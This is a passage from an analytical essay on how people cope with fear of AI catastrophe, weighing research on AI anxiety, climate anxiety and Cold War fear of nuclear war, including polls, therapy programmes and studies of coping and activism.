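Psychiatrists do not recognise anxiety about AI as a disorder. *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026) reviews the research and treats this anxiety as a stress response that can worsen existing problems. It identifies five kinds: worry about failing to keep up with the technology, about losing one's job and role, about systems that watch people or make decisions nobody can explain, about machines that seem human, and about a catastrophe that threatens human survival. These worries can reinforce each other, so a translator who first worries about her income may come to worry about human survival.

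Most of the research Jo found asked people about their anxiety and symptoms at a single moment, so it can't show which came first. In a study of 217 Romanian adults, for example, stress from AI technology accounted for about 12% of the variation in anxiety. The technology may have made some of them anxious, but others may have found it stressful because they were already anxious. The study also measured general stress from using technology, which is very different from fear of extinction.

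Jo asks clinicians to judge whether a patient's fear reflects a realistic risk or is out of proportion to the threat. A therapist can do this for a bookkeeper who fears losing her job by finding out how her trade is doing. Judging a fear of AI catastrophe is much harder, because the therapist has no better estimate of the probability than the patient, and a patient who trains AI models for a living may have a better-informed one. Bella's first therapist seems to have overlooked this when treating her fear as irrational.

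A clinician can assess the harm a person's fear is doing without deciding how likely catastrophe is. Jo recommends looking at how the fear affects the person's sleep, work and relationships, and at whether they have thoughts of suicide. A man who reads AI news until four every morning probably needs help even if he puts p(doom) at only 5%, whereas one who puts it at 80% but sleeps well and sees his friends doesn't need treatment for his estimate.

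Some of the treatments Jo describes suit this fear better than others. *Cognitive behavioural therapy* (CBT) teaches people to notice a frightening thought, examine the evidence for it and replace it with a more balanced one. In Jo's example, someone who thinks AI will completely replace his job learns to think that it will take over some tasks while his judgement still matters. A therapist who tried this with "AI will probably kill my family" would soon be debating AI alignment with the patient. CBT could still help with related thoughts, such as "If I take Sunday off, I am letting everyone die", which is false however likely catastrophe is.

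*Acceptance and commitment therapy* does not involve arguing over whether the thought is true. The patient practises seeing it as a thought he is having, then considers what he wants to do today given what he cares about. This is close to what Duleba and Sabien recommend, although neither offers it as a treatment. *Meaning-centred psychotherapy* helps people whose sense of worth depends entirely on one role to find it in other parts of their lives. Jo has in mind workers whom AI may replace, but the treatment might suit Chang, who identified so strongly with AI safety that he got a tattoo of a paperclip, a reference to a well-known story about an AI that turns the world into paperclips.

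Jo also recommends teaching patients how AI works, since people who understand it better tend to be less anxious about it. This may help someone who imagines that a chatbot is watching her, but it would not have helped the staff of the AI Security Institute, who already understand the models extremely well. Few studies have tested any of these treatments on people with anxiety about AI, so Jo's recommendations rest mainly on how well the treatments work for other kinds of distress.

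### Most people see a risk and carry on

If believing in the danger were enough to make people ill, much of the American public would be ill. In mid-September 2026, just after Coxon's resignation, a Public First poll for Politico asked 2,064 American adults whether advanced AI would someday destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 17% thought this almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival, though Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others.

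Far fewer people seem to be suffering. A survey by Thriveworks, a therapy company with a commercial interest in a high number, found that one in four Americans felt anxious about AI, according to KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026). Even if that figure is right and all the anxious people are among the 63% who see at least a moderate risk, they make up at most 40% of that group. The true share is probably lower, since some people are anxious about AI only because of their jobs.

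This is only weak evidence that the belief is harmless. Telling a pollster that there is a moderate risk "someday" is very different from expecting roughly even odds within three years, as Christiano does. Some respondents may also be expressing party loyalty more than estimating the danger, and people who answer for that reason won't be very distressed by what they say. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans, and President Trump had been calling fears of extinction a hoax.

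People's behaviour has changed even less than their mood. In a YouGov survey for Yahoo in October 2025, 53% of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. SmarterArticles argues that if Americans really believed what they tell pollsters, there would be petitions, boycotts and a bloc of voters who cared about little else. But when protesters marched through King's Cross in London on 28 February 2026, in what the organisers called the largest protest yet about AI safety, only about 300 people took part. AI was not among the 16 national problems that Gallup asked Americans about that March. In the YouGov survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

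The gap is real, but these facts make it look larger than it is. The march took place in another country, more than six months before the September polls, so its size isn't evidence of how Americans reacted to Coxon. Gallup's respondents couldn't pick AI because it wasn't on the list of 16 problems they were given. Using a chatbot is also a poor test of whether someone is worried, because a father who stops using one to summarise documents gives himself more reading without changing humanity's chances.

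It is also unclear how a person who sees a moderate risk ought to behave. At a p(doom) of 10% or 20%, most people should still save for old age, and they need not be miserable. They might reasonably want politicians to act, and polls suggest that they do. Politico's poll found 48% in favour of pausing AI development and 31% in favour of continuing it, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted it slowed rather than stopped. Voting for that every two years is roughly what most people do about most of their worries.

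Some of the gap probably comes from people feeling that nothing they do would matter. In that case their calm has a drawback, because a public that worries without writing letters is easier to ignore. The people who do act may then feel that nobody around them takes the danger seriously. One person who had tried to help with AI safety outside the San Francisco Bay Area found it "crazymaking" to get so little understanding from people nearby, and advised others like them to contact their representatives every month or two and otherwise try not to think about it.

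### Support and whether it works

The best-documented programme for people in this community is the CBT Lab that Rethink Wellbeing runs for effective altruists. Small groups meet for about 12 weeks and learn cognitive behavioural therapy techniques with the help of a trained peer. By early 2026 more than 150 people had taken part in three rounds, and the organisation reported strong improvements in their wellbeing. One of its staff has said that participants may also gain four to eight productive hours a week. Rethink Wellbeing planned to prioritise people in AI safety in its next round, in November 2026, and to offer the places free.

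It does not mention a comparison group, and without one the improvements are hard to interpret. People tend to sign up for a course like this when they feel particularly bad, and many of them would feel better three months later anyway. For example, participants' average score on a standard anxiety questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 21, might fall from 14 to 9 during the course. If the average for similar people still waiting for a place fell from 14 to 11 in the same period, the course would be responsible for two of the five points. The final scores may also leave out participants who quit because the course wasn't helping.

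Rethink Wellbeing could test this cheaply the next time it has more applicants than places, by drawing lots to decide who starts now and who starts in 12 weeks. It would measure both groups at the start and again just before the second group begins. With about 75 people in each group, roughly the number who have taken part so far, the comparison would probably detect a moderate benefit but might miss a small one. CBT has a good record with ordinary anxiety and depression, so there is reason to expect some benefit, but nobody has tested whether it works as well for this group, whose main fear may be realistic.

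Other kinds of help exist, but evidence about them is harder to find. A directory for effective altruists lists 80 therapists and coaches, yet one coach who has worked in the community for nearly five years reported only about a dozen enquiries from its members outside conferences. Fewer than half of these led to formal coaching. Perhaps people don't know that the help exists, or can't tell which therapists will take their fear seriously. One person who used the existing lists to look for a therapist did not find them very useful. For the wider public, KIRO 7 reported therapists' suggestions to keep a journal, question negative thoughts and concentrate on human experiences. These suggestions are harmless and may well help, but they are general advice for anxious people.

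Employers could do more about the causes that have nothing to do with extinction. They could offer longer contracts, discourage managers from admiring people who never take a day off, and tell rejected applicants what they lacked. A former safety specialist in another industry recalled that regular meetings with counterparts at other organisations had made the work less lonely, although the meetings' purpose was purely technical. Measures like these would help Dmitry, Ezra and Chang however likely catastrophe is, but Alex and Bella would still need someone to talk to about the catastrophe itself.

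## What climate anxiety shows

Nobody seems to have tracked over several years how people who expect AI catastrophe fare, but psychologists have done something close to this with climate change. Most research on *climate anxiety* (anxiety or worry about climate change) is recent. *What is ‘climate anxiety’?* (Dunne, 2025) describes an analysis of 94 studies, 81 of them from after 2020. People with a high p(doom) disagree about whether expecting a disaster disables people and whether working to prevent it protects them or wears them out, and this research bears on both questions.

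### Ten thousand young people

Hickman, Marks and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, 1,000 in each of ten countries, for *Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government* (2021). Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. Fifty-six percent agreed that "humanity is doomed", and 39% were hesitant to have children.

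These figures seem to show that expecting disaster disables people, but the results for individual countries make this less clear.

| Country | Agreed that humanity is doomed | Said their feelings about climate change harmed daily life |
|---|---|---|
| India | 74% | 74% |
| Philippines | 73% | 74% |
| UK | 51% | 28% |
| US | 46% | 26% |
| Nigeria | 42% | 66% |

In the UK, at least 23% of the sample thought humanity was doomed and reported no harm to their daily lives. In Nigeria, at least 24% reported harm without thinking humanity was doomed. People in countries that climate change had already hit hard tended to report more harm, so some of the distress was probably a response to floods and storms they had lived through. Among equally worried people, those who felt betrayed by governments had more bleak thoughts about the future.

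Participants didn't know the survey's topic when they agreed to take part, so it should not have attracted especially worried people. But Hickman and colleagues had to write their own questions because no suitable standard ones existed. Most allowed only "yes", "no" or "prefer not to say", and people tend to agree with statements put to them that way. Someone who said humanity was doomed might have meant extinction within their lifetime or a general gloom about politics. The survey shows that bleak beliefs about the future are common among young people, but it can't show how ill those beliefs make them because it didn't measure mental health.

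### How closely anxiety tracks depression and action

Two reviews estimate the size of these links. Rana, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta‐analysis on the relationship of eco‐emotions*, combined 37 studies of young adults' mental health. *How Does Eco-Anxiety Relate to Pro-Environmental Behavior?* (2026) combined 20 studies of whether anxious people do more for the environment, with 34,206 participants in total.

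Both reviews report a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. The last column of the table converts each correlation into a percentage, assuming that scores follow a bell-shaped curve. For depression, for example, this is the percentage of the more climate-anxious half of people who have above-average depression scores. It would be 50% if climate anxiety and depression were unrelated.

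| What goes with climate anxiety | *r* | Share of the more anxious half who score above average on it |
|---|---|---|
| General anxiety | 0.34 | 61% |
| Stress | 0.30 | 60% |
| Depression | 0.29 | 59% |
| Depression, corrected for missing studies | 0.18 | 56% |
| Public action, such as campaigning | 0.36 | 62% |
| Private action, such as saving energy | 0.22 | 57% |

People with more climate anxiety are somewhat more likely both to be depressed and to campaign. This is why Clara Kühner, who led the analysis of 94 studies, told Dunne that climate anxiety is "a double-edged sword". Her team also found that these associations went beyond those of general anxiety. This is weak evidence against the idea that people who dread climate change are just anxious people who have settled on a topic, as Valentine suspects of many who dread AI.

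The averages hide large differences between studies. The review of action estimated that the true correlation in a new setting could be anywhere from −0.22 to 0.61, so in some places anxious people may do less than calm ones. For depression, the range also included zero. *The psychosocial impact of climate change* (Leiva-Bianchi, Ahumada-Méndez and colleagues, 2026) reports eight analyses of climate change and mental health, all with large differences between studies. The corrected figure for depression is lower because small studies with weak results seem to be missing from the literature, perhaps because nobody published them.

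The questionnaires also make the findings hard to interpret. Some count difficulty in functioning as part of climate anxiety, but depressed people have that difficulty whatever they think about the climate. Others count a readiness to act. In *Climate anxiety, pro-environmental behavior, and perceived barriers in university students*, a study of American students, this readiness predicted what people did, while the distress itself predicted little. People who are motivated to act can be expected to do so, and the result doesn't show that making people more frightened would make them more useful.

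None of these correlations can show whether climate anxiety causes depression. A woman who was depressed at 25 might be more worried about the climate at 30 and still depressed at 32, and a survey at 32 would make the worry look like the cause. To address this problem, *Does concern regarding climate change impact subsequent mental health?* (Major-Smith, Halstead and Major-Smith, 2025) used data from a project that has followed people in the Avon area of England since before they were born. At about 30, 41% of participants said they were very concerned about climate change and 48% were somewhat concerned. One to two years later, they answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and well-being. After allowing for earlier mental health, personality, income and other differences, the study found little evidence that concern had worsened participants' mental health.

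This study is the best evidence here on whether the belief itself does harm, and it is reassuring. But only about 8% of the 5,146 participants had complete data on every variable, and it measured concern, which is milder than anxiety. For people with a high p(doom), the focus on concern is partly an advantage, because concern is closer to a belief about the danger than to dread of it. But someone can be very concerned about the climate and still expect to grow old, and the study provides no evidence about people who don't.

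### Three ways of coping

Maria Ojala, who studies young people in Sweden, has tried to explain why the same worry affects people so differently. She distinguishes three ways of coping, which the review *Eco-anxiety in children* describes. In *problem-focused coping*, people do something about the threat, such as looking for information or changing how they travel. In *emotion-focused coping*, they try to get rid of the bad feeling by playing down the danger, distracting themselves or turning to friends. In *meaning-focused coping*, they draw on values and beliefs to produce good feelings while still facing the threat. This suits problems that nobody can solve quickly. *Understanding the Spectrum of Anxiety Responses to Climate Change* lists some of the forms it took among 348 young Swedes, such as taking a long historical view, or trusting scientists, politicians, the environmental movement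 or humanity in general.

In that group, hope came mostly from meaning-focused coping, while people usually managed worry by distancing themselves from the subject or tackling the problem. *Positive Youth Development in the Context of Climate Change* describes a later study by Ojala of 321 teenagers with an average age of 17. Both problem-focused and meaning-focused coping were associated with more environmentally friendly behaviour and a stronger belief that such behaviour makes a difference.

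According to *Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change*, Ojala found that young people who relied on problem-focused coping had more negative feelings, but that this effect was weaker if they also used meaning-focused coping. *Meaning making and fostering radical hope* offers a likely reason. Acting on a problem can be empowering, but it can also make people feel personally responsible for something no individual can solve, and then they feel guilty or burn out.

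Dmitry, the student who worked on AI safety at all hours until he collapsed, seems to have had plenty of the first kind of coping and little of the third. A researcher in that position may do better if she can trust her colleagues to carry on while she takes a holiday. Trust can also be an excuse to do nothing, as it is for somebody who feels better because they trust the AI companies to sort everything out. The teenagers Ojala studied did more when they used meaning-focused coping, which suggests that trust was not an excuse for most of them. However, they may have had better grounds for trust than people who fear AI do.

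Researchers have not yet tested Ojala's scheme in many other populations. Her results are also correlations, so perhaps cheerful people find it easier to take a long historical view.

### Whether acting protects people

Many therapists and campaigners tell anxious people to get involved. The study that best supports this advice is a 2022 survey of 284 Americans aged 18 to 35 by Schwartz and colleagues. According to *Climate Change Impacts on Mental Health Will Lead to Increased Digitization*, the survey found that climate anxiety was less closely linked to depression among people who took part in collective action, but not among those who took individual action. One of the researchers told Yale's student newspaper that collective activism might even serve as a treatment (*Yale researchers find collective activism can be a buffer for ecoanxiety*, Yale Daily News).

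A weaker link between anxiety and depression among campaigners doesn't show that campaigning protects them from depression. Suppose that among people who never campaign, the calm ones score 4 on a depression scale and the anxious ones score 10, while among campaigners, the calm ones score 9 and the anxious ones score 10. Anxiety makes much less difference among the campaigners, but the anxious campaigners are as depressed as the anxious non-campaigners, and the calm campaigners are more depressed than the calm non-campaigners. To show protection, a study would have to find that anxious campaigners are less depressed than equally anxious people who don't campaign, and then rule out other reasons for the difference.

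In the researchers' own interviews, some distressed students described feeling "kind of paralyzed" and said they did nothing, or only recycled. Depression drains people's energy, so it may keep them away from meetings, which would make activists look healthier even if activism did nothing for them. Activists who burn out and quit also leave the active group, which could have the same effect.

Other studies suggest the opposite. In a Canadian survey, *The relationships among nature connectedness, climate anxiety, climate action, climate knowledge*, individual action was associated with less distress and collective action with more. An earlier study of people who had been through severe bushfires found the same pattern. In *Climate Change Worry in Italian Young Adults*, the more active groups were more confident that they could make a difference but had worse mental health than the less active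 groups. Activism might be wearing these people down, since it involves a lot of bad news and sometimes hostility, but distress may also have driven them to join.

The Avon study found that the relation between concern and later mental health did not depend on how many things participants did for the climate or on whether they believed such things help. But it asked only about individual actions. *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action* notes that most existing studies questioned people only once, so it sets out to follow young activists over time. Until such research produces results, or a trial invites a random half of anxious volunteers to join a campaign, nobody can say whether collective action protects people's mental health. Van der Lugt's claim that pessimistic activists last longer than hopeful ones may be true, but it also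 needs testing, which would require following both groups for years and counting who quits.

A person who fears AI catastrophe can still have good reason to join a campaign, because the cause needs people and the company may be pleasant. She shouldn't count on campaigning to cure her dread. If she feels worse after six months of meetings, she hasn't necessarily done anything wrong.

### Deep Adaptation and its critics

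Climate activists have also argued about dying with dignity. In July 2018 an institute at the University of Cumbria published Jem Bendell's paper *Deep Adaptation*. In it, Bendell asks readers to accept that "we face inevitable near-term societal collapse" (quoted in an article on the website Resilience) and to prepare for lawlessness and a breakdown of normal life. The paper became popular, and the protest movement Extinction Rebellion helped spread it.

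Two years later, three scientifically trained members of the climate movement attacked it in *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation* (Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt, 2020). They called the claim that runaway warming has made collapse inevitable "not only wrong" but damaging to the movement. A version of their critique in The Ecologist, *Is Deep Adaptation flawed science?*, accuses Bendell of relying on pseudoscience and never mentioning justice. The Resilience article accepts much of Bendell's diagnosis but shares the practical worry that people who are busy preparing for doom will not push for political and economic change.

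Bendell had already invited critics to be specific. In *The worst argument to try to win* (2020), he responds to comments from two climate scientists, Gavin Schmidt of NASA and Wolfgang Knorr of Lund University. In annotations on the later critique, he adds that he spoke at a 2019 Extinction Rebellion launch about cutting carbon "without fairy tales of fixing the climate". *Toward radical responses to polycrisis* (2022), a defence of his ideas in Resilience, points to followers who organised humanitarian work in southern India and local food production in Hungary. It argues that Deep Adaptation is defeatist only for people whose only idea of victory is keeping industrial consumer society going.

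The critics' second charge doesn't depend on the first. Even if Bendell were right about collapse, telling people so might stop them from cutting emissions that would make it worse. The projects in India and Hungary show that not all his readers sink into apathy, but not that they do as much as before to prevent the disaster. Growing vegetables in Hungary is a way to live through a collapse, but it does little to avert one. The projects also don't show how many readers gave up, because those who did wouldn't have started one.

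Believing that disaster is inevitable probably matters more than feeling gloomy about it, because it leaves no reason to work on prevention, at least when the disaster is all or nothing. Yudkowsky's idea of dignity, by contrast, makes sense only if the odds can still improve. Bendell's advice also assumes survivors, who could use skills such as growing food after a social collapse. No such preparation is possible for extinction, so people who accept that prospect must choose between prevention and ordinary life.

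*Deep Adaptation & its critics* (2020) makes a different defence, arguing that Bendell leads a spiritual movement and that debating the data misses the impulse behind it. This may well explain why people find comfort in the movement. But his followers still make plans based on a prediction, and it matters to them whether it is right.

### Whether messages of doom stop people from acting

Experiments can show more clearly than surveys whether gloomy messages make people give up, because survey respondents who have already given up may seek out gloomy messages. In the largest experiment, published in 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues tested eleven short messages and exercises on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. A "doom and gloom" message increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media more than any of the others. But none of the eleven increased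 the effort people put into a tedious task that funded tree planting, and several reduced it.

Fear might increase sharing without increasing work because sharing a frightening post takes only a second. Coxon's posts about AI spread just as easily, and very few of the people who saw them can have changed what they do all day. This gives some support to Yudkowsky, who thinks open talk of danger helps by reaching more people, and some to Ladish, who worries that constant predictions of failure discourage the people doing the work. But the experiment tested one brief message, and a researcher who hears every week for years that her field will fail is in a different situation.

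*Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents* notes that intense anxiety can sometimes paralyse people, but that anxiety can be useful and may move them to act when they also have hope and ways of coping. If so, a warning may work better when it also gives people something to hope for.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The harm from climate change is gradual and partial, so a campaigner who misses one target can work toward the next, and she can see emissions rise or fall each year. People expect AI catastrophe to be sudden and total, so a safety researcher may never learn whether her work is helping until it is too late to try anything else. Climate change is also already destroying homes, which accounts for some of the distress in places such as the Philippines. Fear of AI catastrophe is nearly all about the future, so the rates of distress found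 in climate surveys may overstate how much distress expectation alone causes.

Scientists also agree more about climate change than about AI. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the research for governments, says that human activities have "unequivocally caused global warming". Even so, 48% of the young people in Hickman's survey who talked about the subject said that others had ignored or dismissed them. Someone who fears AI catastrophe can expect to be dismissed more, since some respected scientists put the risk at almost zero. But the agreement on climate change is about the warming and its causes, and a young person who concludes that humanity is doomed has gone well beyond it, as Bendell's critics would say.

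The most important difference may be in what people can do. The Avon researchers asked participants about 17 things a person might do for the climate, such as flying less or eating less meat, and the average participant had done about five of them for that reason. Each makes a tiny but real difference. Nobody could write a similar list for AI, because a few companies and governments decide how the technology develops. A researcher at one of those companies has far more influence than almost any climate activist, and so has more reason to feel guilty on her days off. A nurse who is just as frightened can vote, write to her representative and join a march, but on many evenings she can do nothing more about the problem, so problem-focused coping can't help her.

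## What the fear of nuclear war shows

Nuclear war is more like an AI catastrophe than climate change is. It could begin with almost no warning, kill most people alive, and result from the decisions of a handful of leaders. A nurse who feared it in 1983 could do about as little to prevent it as a nurse who fears AI can now. But two rival countries have had the bomb for more than 75 years, long enough to see how some frightened people's plans turned out.

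### Lifton and the survivors of Hiroshima

When the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton went to Hiroshima in 1962, he was amazed that nobody had made a comprehensive psychological study of the survivors. *Beyond the “Empire of Trauma”* (Zwigenberg, 2023) reports that other researchers had questioned them, but with different aims. Most of the Americans wanted to learn how to protect their own cities, and the Japanese psychologist Kubo Yoshitoshi wanted to use survivors' opinions to promote peace. Lifton wanted to know what the bomb had done to the survivors. He found that many had shut down emotionally, which he called *psychic numbing* and later described to Michigan Public (2023) as "a diminished capacity or inclination to feel". He thought survivors needed to come out of it, at least partly, before they could help rebuild their society.

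Lifton believed that nuclear weapons also affected people who had never been near one. He argued that people can bear knowing they will die partly because they feel that something of them will continue. Lifton (1970) lists five sources of this *symbolic immortality*: children and their descendants, works and influence on others, religious faith, nature, and experiences so intense that time and death seem to disappear. A teacher might expect her granddaughters to cook from her recipes, her pupils to pass on what she taught them, and the river behind her house to keep flowing.

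A nuclear war could leave no granddaughters or pupils, and might poison the river. Lifton thought that even a religious victory over death had become harder to be certain of. *The Death of Everyone* (Bregman, 2014) explains that Lifton held, in his later book *The Broken Connection*, that the mere possibility of everyone dying defeats every form of symbolic immortality. Of these forms, intense experience depends least on a future, and Lifton suspected that people in the 1960s were turning to drugs partly because the other four had failed them. He reached this view four decades before Scheffler's lectures, but he was explaining how people feel, whereas Scheffler also asked what would still be worth doing.

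Lifton's evidence was much better for survivors than for everyone else. He interviewed 75 survivors over six months. He chose about half at random from an official list and the other half because they had been active in campaigns and other work connected with the bomb. He called his method partly speculative, and the most speculative step was to apply the idea of numbing to a whole age. An accountant who never thinks about the bomb may be numb, or he may think war is unlikely or be busy with a sick child. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to find something that numb people do and the others don't.

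### What children said

Sibylle Escalona, a psychologist in New York, worried most about children. In pilot studies in 1962 and 1963, her group asked 311 people aged 10 to 17 to imagine the world in about ten years, say how they would like it to be different, and make three wishes. The answers included flying cars, robots and cures for disease. Although the questions did not refer directly to war, *Children's responses to the nuclear war threat* (Escalona, 1964) reports that 70% brought up war or peace, and that one child's whole answer was "We be dead."

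Escalona warned against drawing general conclusions, since the group had used four versions of the questionnaire and surveyed only children from the New York area. Some also answered in October and November 1962, around the Cuban missile crisis. Yet she was convinced that doubt about humanity's future was seriously harming children's development. She thought children learn to be adults by copying people who seem competent, and no adult seemed able to deal with the bomb. Her study didn't measure development, so it didn't test this claim.

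The next well-known study was by the psychiatrists John Mack and William Beardslee, who worked on the question for the American Psychiatric Association. Between 1978 and 1980 they gave questionnaires to 1,143 high school students in three cities. The first version included the questions "What does the word nuclear bring to mind?" and "What effects has the threat of nuclear war had on you?" Many answers were bleak, and most students were concerned about some aspect of the threat. According to The Harvard Crimson (1984), Mack told a congressional committee in 1983 that children's worry had grown since 1975.

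These questions invite gloomy answers. A boy who wasn't thinking about nuclear war will probably still write something about death when a psychiatrist asks how the threat of it has affected him. Beardslee (1986), in *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War*, concedes that the sample was unsystematic, that the students knew what the researchers were interested in, and that nobody had asked how nuclear war compared with their other worries. He then reviews surveys that avoided at least some of these faults.

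| Who answered | How the subject came up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6,851 Finns aged 12 to 18 | They named their three main fears in a survey about health | 81% named war |
| 913 Californians aged 11 to 19, in 1983 | Nuclear war was one of 20 possible worries | 58% worried, the third-highest worry |
| American boys in their last year of school, in 1982 | Nuclear war was one of several national problems | 31% worried often |
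| 356 students in the Chicago area, in 1983 and 1984 | They named problems facing the world | About 20% named nuclear war or nuclear energy |

So Mack and Beardslee's questions had not created the fear, although its apparent extent depended heavily on how researchers asked about it. The Californians worried most about their parents dying, and second about bad grades. The survey of school leavers is especially useful because between 16,000 and 19,000 students answered the same questions every year. In 1976, only 7% of the boys worried often about nuclear war. In 1982, 36% of girls and 35% of boys at least mostly agreed that nuclear or biological annihilation would probably be the fate of all mankind within their lifetimes. Most students that year also agreed that the human race had come through tough times before and would do so again.

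The psychiatrist Robert Coles objected that the fear was found mainly among upper-class children whose parents campaigned against the bomb, and that some of them might be pretending. He based this on long interviews but didn't say how many children he interviewed or how he chose them. The school-leavers survey contradicts him, since students who weren't planning to go to college were more pessimistic than those who were. Escalona's results suggest how he might have got his impression. In a group made up of most of her poorest children, only 39% mentioned war, compared with every child in the richest group, because the poor children had jobs, gangs and food to think about first. The poor children who did mention war were at least as pessimistic as the richest.

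Nobody found out whether the fear of nuclear war harmed students. Beardslee wrote in 1986 that no study had shown serious psychological damage and that no large study had looked for it. In California, the most worried students had better self-esteem and talked to their parents more. In Toronto, those who reported no fear were the most helpless and the least interested in planning their futures. That is what one would expect if some of them were numb, but they may just have stopped paying attention to something they couldn't influence. In Chicago, students who raised nuclear issues coped no better or worse than the rest.

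### Why most adults did nothing

The psychologist Susan Fiske had a friend with cancer who believed she had a one-in-three chance of dying from it. The friend seldom worried, joined no support group and went on with her normal life. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, Fiske (1986) reviews more than 50 studies and compares the average American to this friend. People in Pittsburgh on average put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, and people in Chicago put it at one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. Yet most seldom thought about nuclear war, and although 77% supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, hardly anyone wrote a letter or signed a petition about it.

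Fiske explains the public's muted response to the nuclear threat without assuming a hidden terror. People mostly pictured nuclear war in the abstract, as rubble and emptiness, while survivors of Hiroshima talked almost entirely about human suffering. Most people do little about any political issue beyond voting, and there was no sign that they expected their actions to affect this one. These reasons explain the survey results at least as well as the idea that people had become numb to their fear. Clinical interviews had uncovered deep fear in some patients, but Fiske points out that nobody knew whether those patients were typical.

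The few people who campaigned against nuclear weapons differed from their neighbours more in how often they thought about nuclear war than in their opinions, though they reported thinking about it for only several minutes a day. They pictured it more concretely, with screaming people and burning buildings. They believed that citizens working together could prevent a war, but not that they would survive one, and they had friends and relatives who supported their activism. They sometimes reported more anxiety than other people but less hopelessness. Survivalists, who stocked shelters, believed that war was survivable but not preventable, and they worried little.

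Anxiety depended on more than how likely people thought nuclear war was. One preliminary survey identified a group of *altruistic fatalists*, who thought that nuclear war was quite possible, that it couldn't be prevented, and that they should do good in the meantime. They were fairly calm, and would have liked Lewis's essay. *Disarmists* had the most worry and anxiety of any group. The fatalists' calm doesn't make fatalism the better policy, because a society of fatalists would never have negotiated a treaty.

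*The Day After*, a television film about the aftermath of a nuclear attack on the United States, aired in November 1983 and gave researchers a chance to study what happens when many people are frightened at once. For a few weeks people thought about nuclear war more, whether or not they had watched the film, and expected its aftermath to be worse. Some called antinuclear groups for information. But repeated studies found no change in their views on arms control or in their belief that they could make a difference, and the White House received no flood of letters. The film made the danger vivid without showing anyone what to do about it. Campaigners who warn about AI could make the same mistake, although Fiske's evidence can't show whether believing they can make a difference leads people to become activists or results from their activism.

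### Macy's groups

Joanna Macy, a Buddhist scholar and antinuclear activist, thought people had shut out their despair because they feared it would overwhelm them or upset others. She began running group workshops in the late 1970s and described them in *Despair and Personal Power in the Nuclear Age* (1983). In one exercise, people sit in pairs. One completes an unfinished sentence, such as one about the world their children will inherit, while the other listens without replying or offering comfort. Later the group discusses what its members want to do and who might help them. Macy considered this despair a healthy response to the state of the world, not an illness, and thought that expressing it would free the energy people had been using to suppress it.

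Her groups spread to other countries and later began to address environmental destruction. Participants have described them as moving and useful, but no controlled trial seems to have tested whether they reduce distress or lead to more action. The workshops offer company and a next step, which Fiske's activists had and *The Day After* lacked. But someone who already thinks about catastrophe all day may not benefit from a weekend of describing it. A good trial would ask people several months later how they felt and what they had done, because a workshop might help with one and not the other.

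### Whether fear of war reduced saving

The fear of nuclear war might have changed the plans even of people who never signed a petition. The economist Joel Slemrod reasoned that a greater threat of war reduces how long people expect to live and so makes them less willing to save. Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, added measures of the perceived threat of war to a standard equation for predicting how much Americans save. One measure was the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets closer to midnight when it judges humanity to be closer to catastrophe. The early research supported the idea, but not conclusively, according to a summary of a later research grant on Grantome.

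The clock is a crude measure. A few experts set it, and they moved its hands only eleven times between 1947 and 1984. With so few changes, the effects of anything else that shifted in the same years, such as inflation or taxes, could be mistaken for effects of fear. The clock also records what experts thought, while the theory is about what savers thought.

*Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) dealt with that second problem by using telephone surveys of individuals from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving and had less ambitious plans to save, even after allowing for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. This is better evidence, but the correlation could still reflect a difference the study didn't account for, such as a general habit of expecting the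 worst. Later history doesn't support the theory much either. After the Cold War ended, Americans saved a smaller share of their income through the 1990s, probably because rising stock prices made them feel rich. Fear of war may well have discouraged some people from saving, but it was at most one influence among several.

### What follows from a war that did not happen

At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was 50% or higher. No such war came. Because they were all predicting the same event, its absence counts as one observation, however many people made the prediction, and it is only weak evidence against an estimate of 50%.

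A longer record gives more evidence. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. The table shows how likely that would have been if the risk had been the same every year.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.03% |

Seventy-seven years without a nuclear war is strong evidence against a steady risk of 10% a year. It is only weak evidence for a risk of 0.1% over 1%, since that outcome is only twice as likely at the lower rate. Yet at 1% a year, a war within 77 years is more likely than not. The people in Pittsburgh and Chicago who put the chance of war in their lifetimes at between a third and a half could therefore have judged the risk correctly and been lucky that no war came.

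The real risk also varied. On 26 September 1983, two months before *The Day After* aired, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. Nobody can say how likely war was that night, but the episode suggests that the danger was real.

Nobody could ever observe that human extinction had happened, but survival is still some evidence against a high risk of it. The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad suggests why. If fifty marksmen all miss, the prisoner has good reason to suspect that they meant to, even though he could not have observed his own death. The strength of the evidence depends on how unlikely survival would have been if the risk were high.

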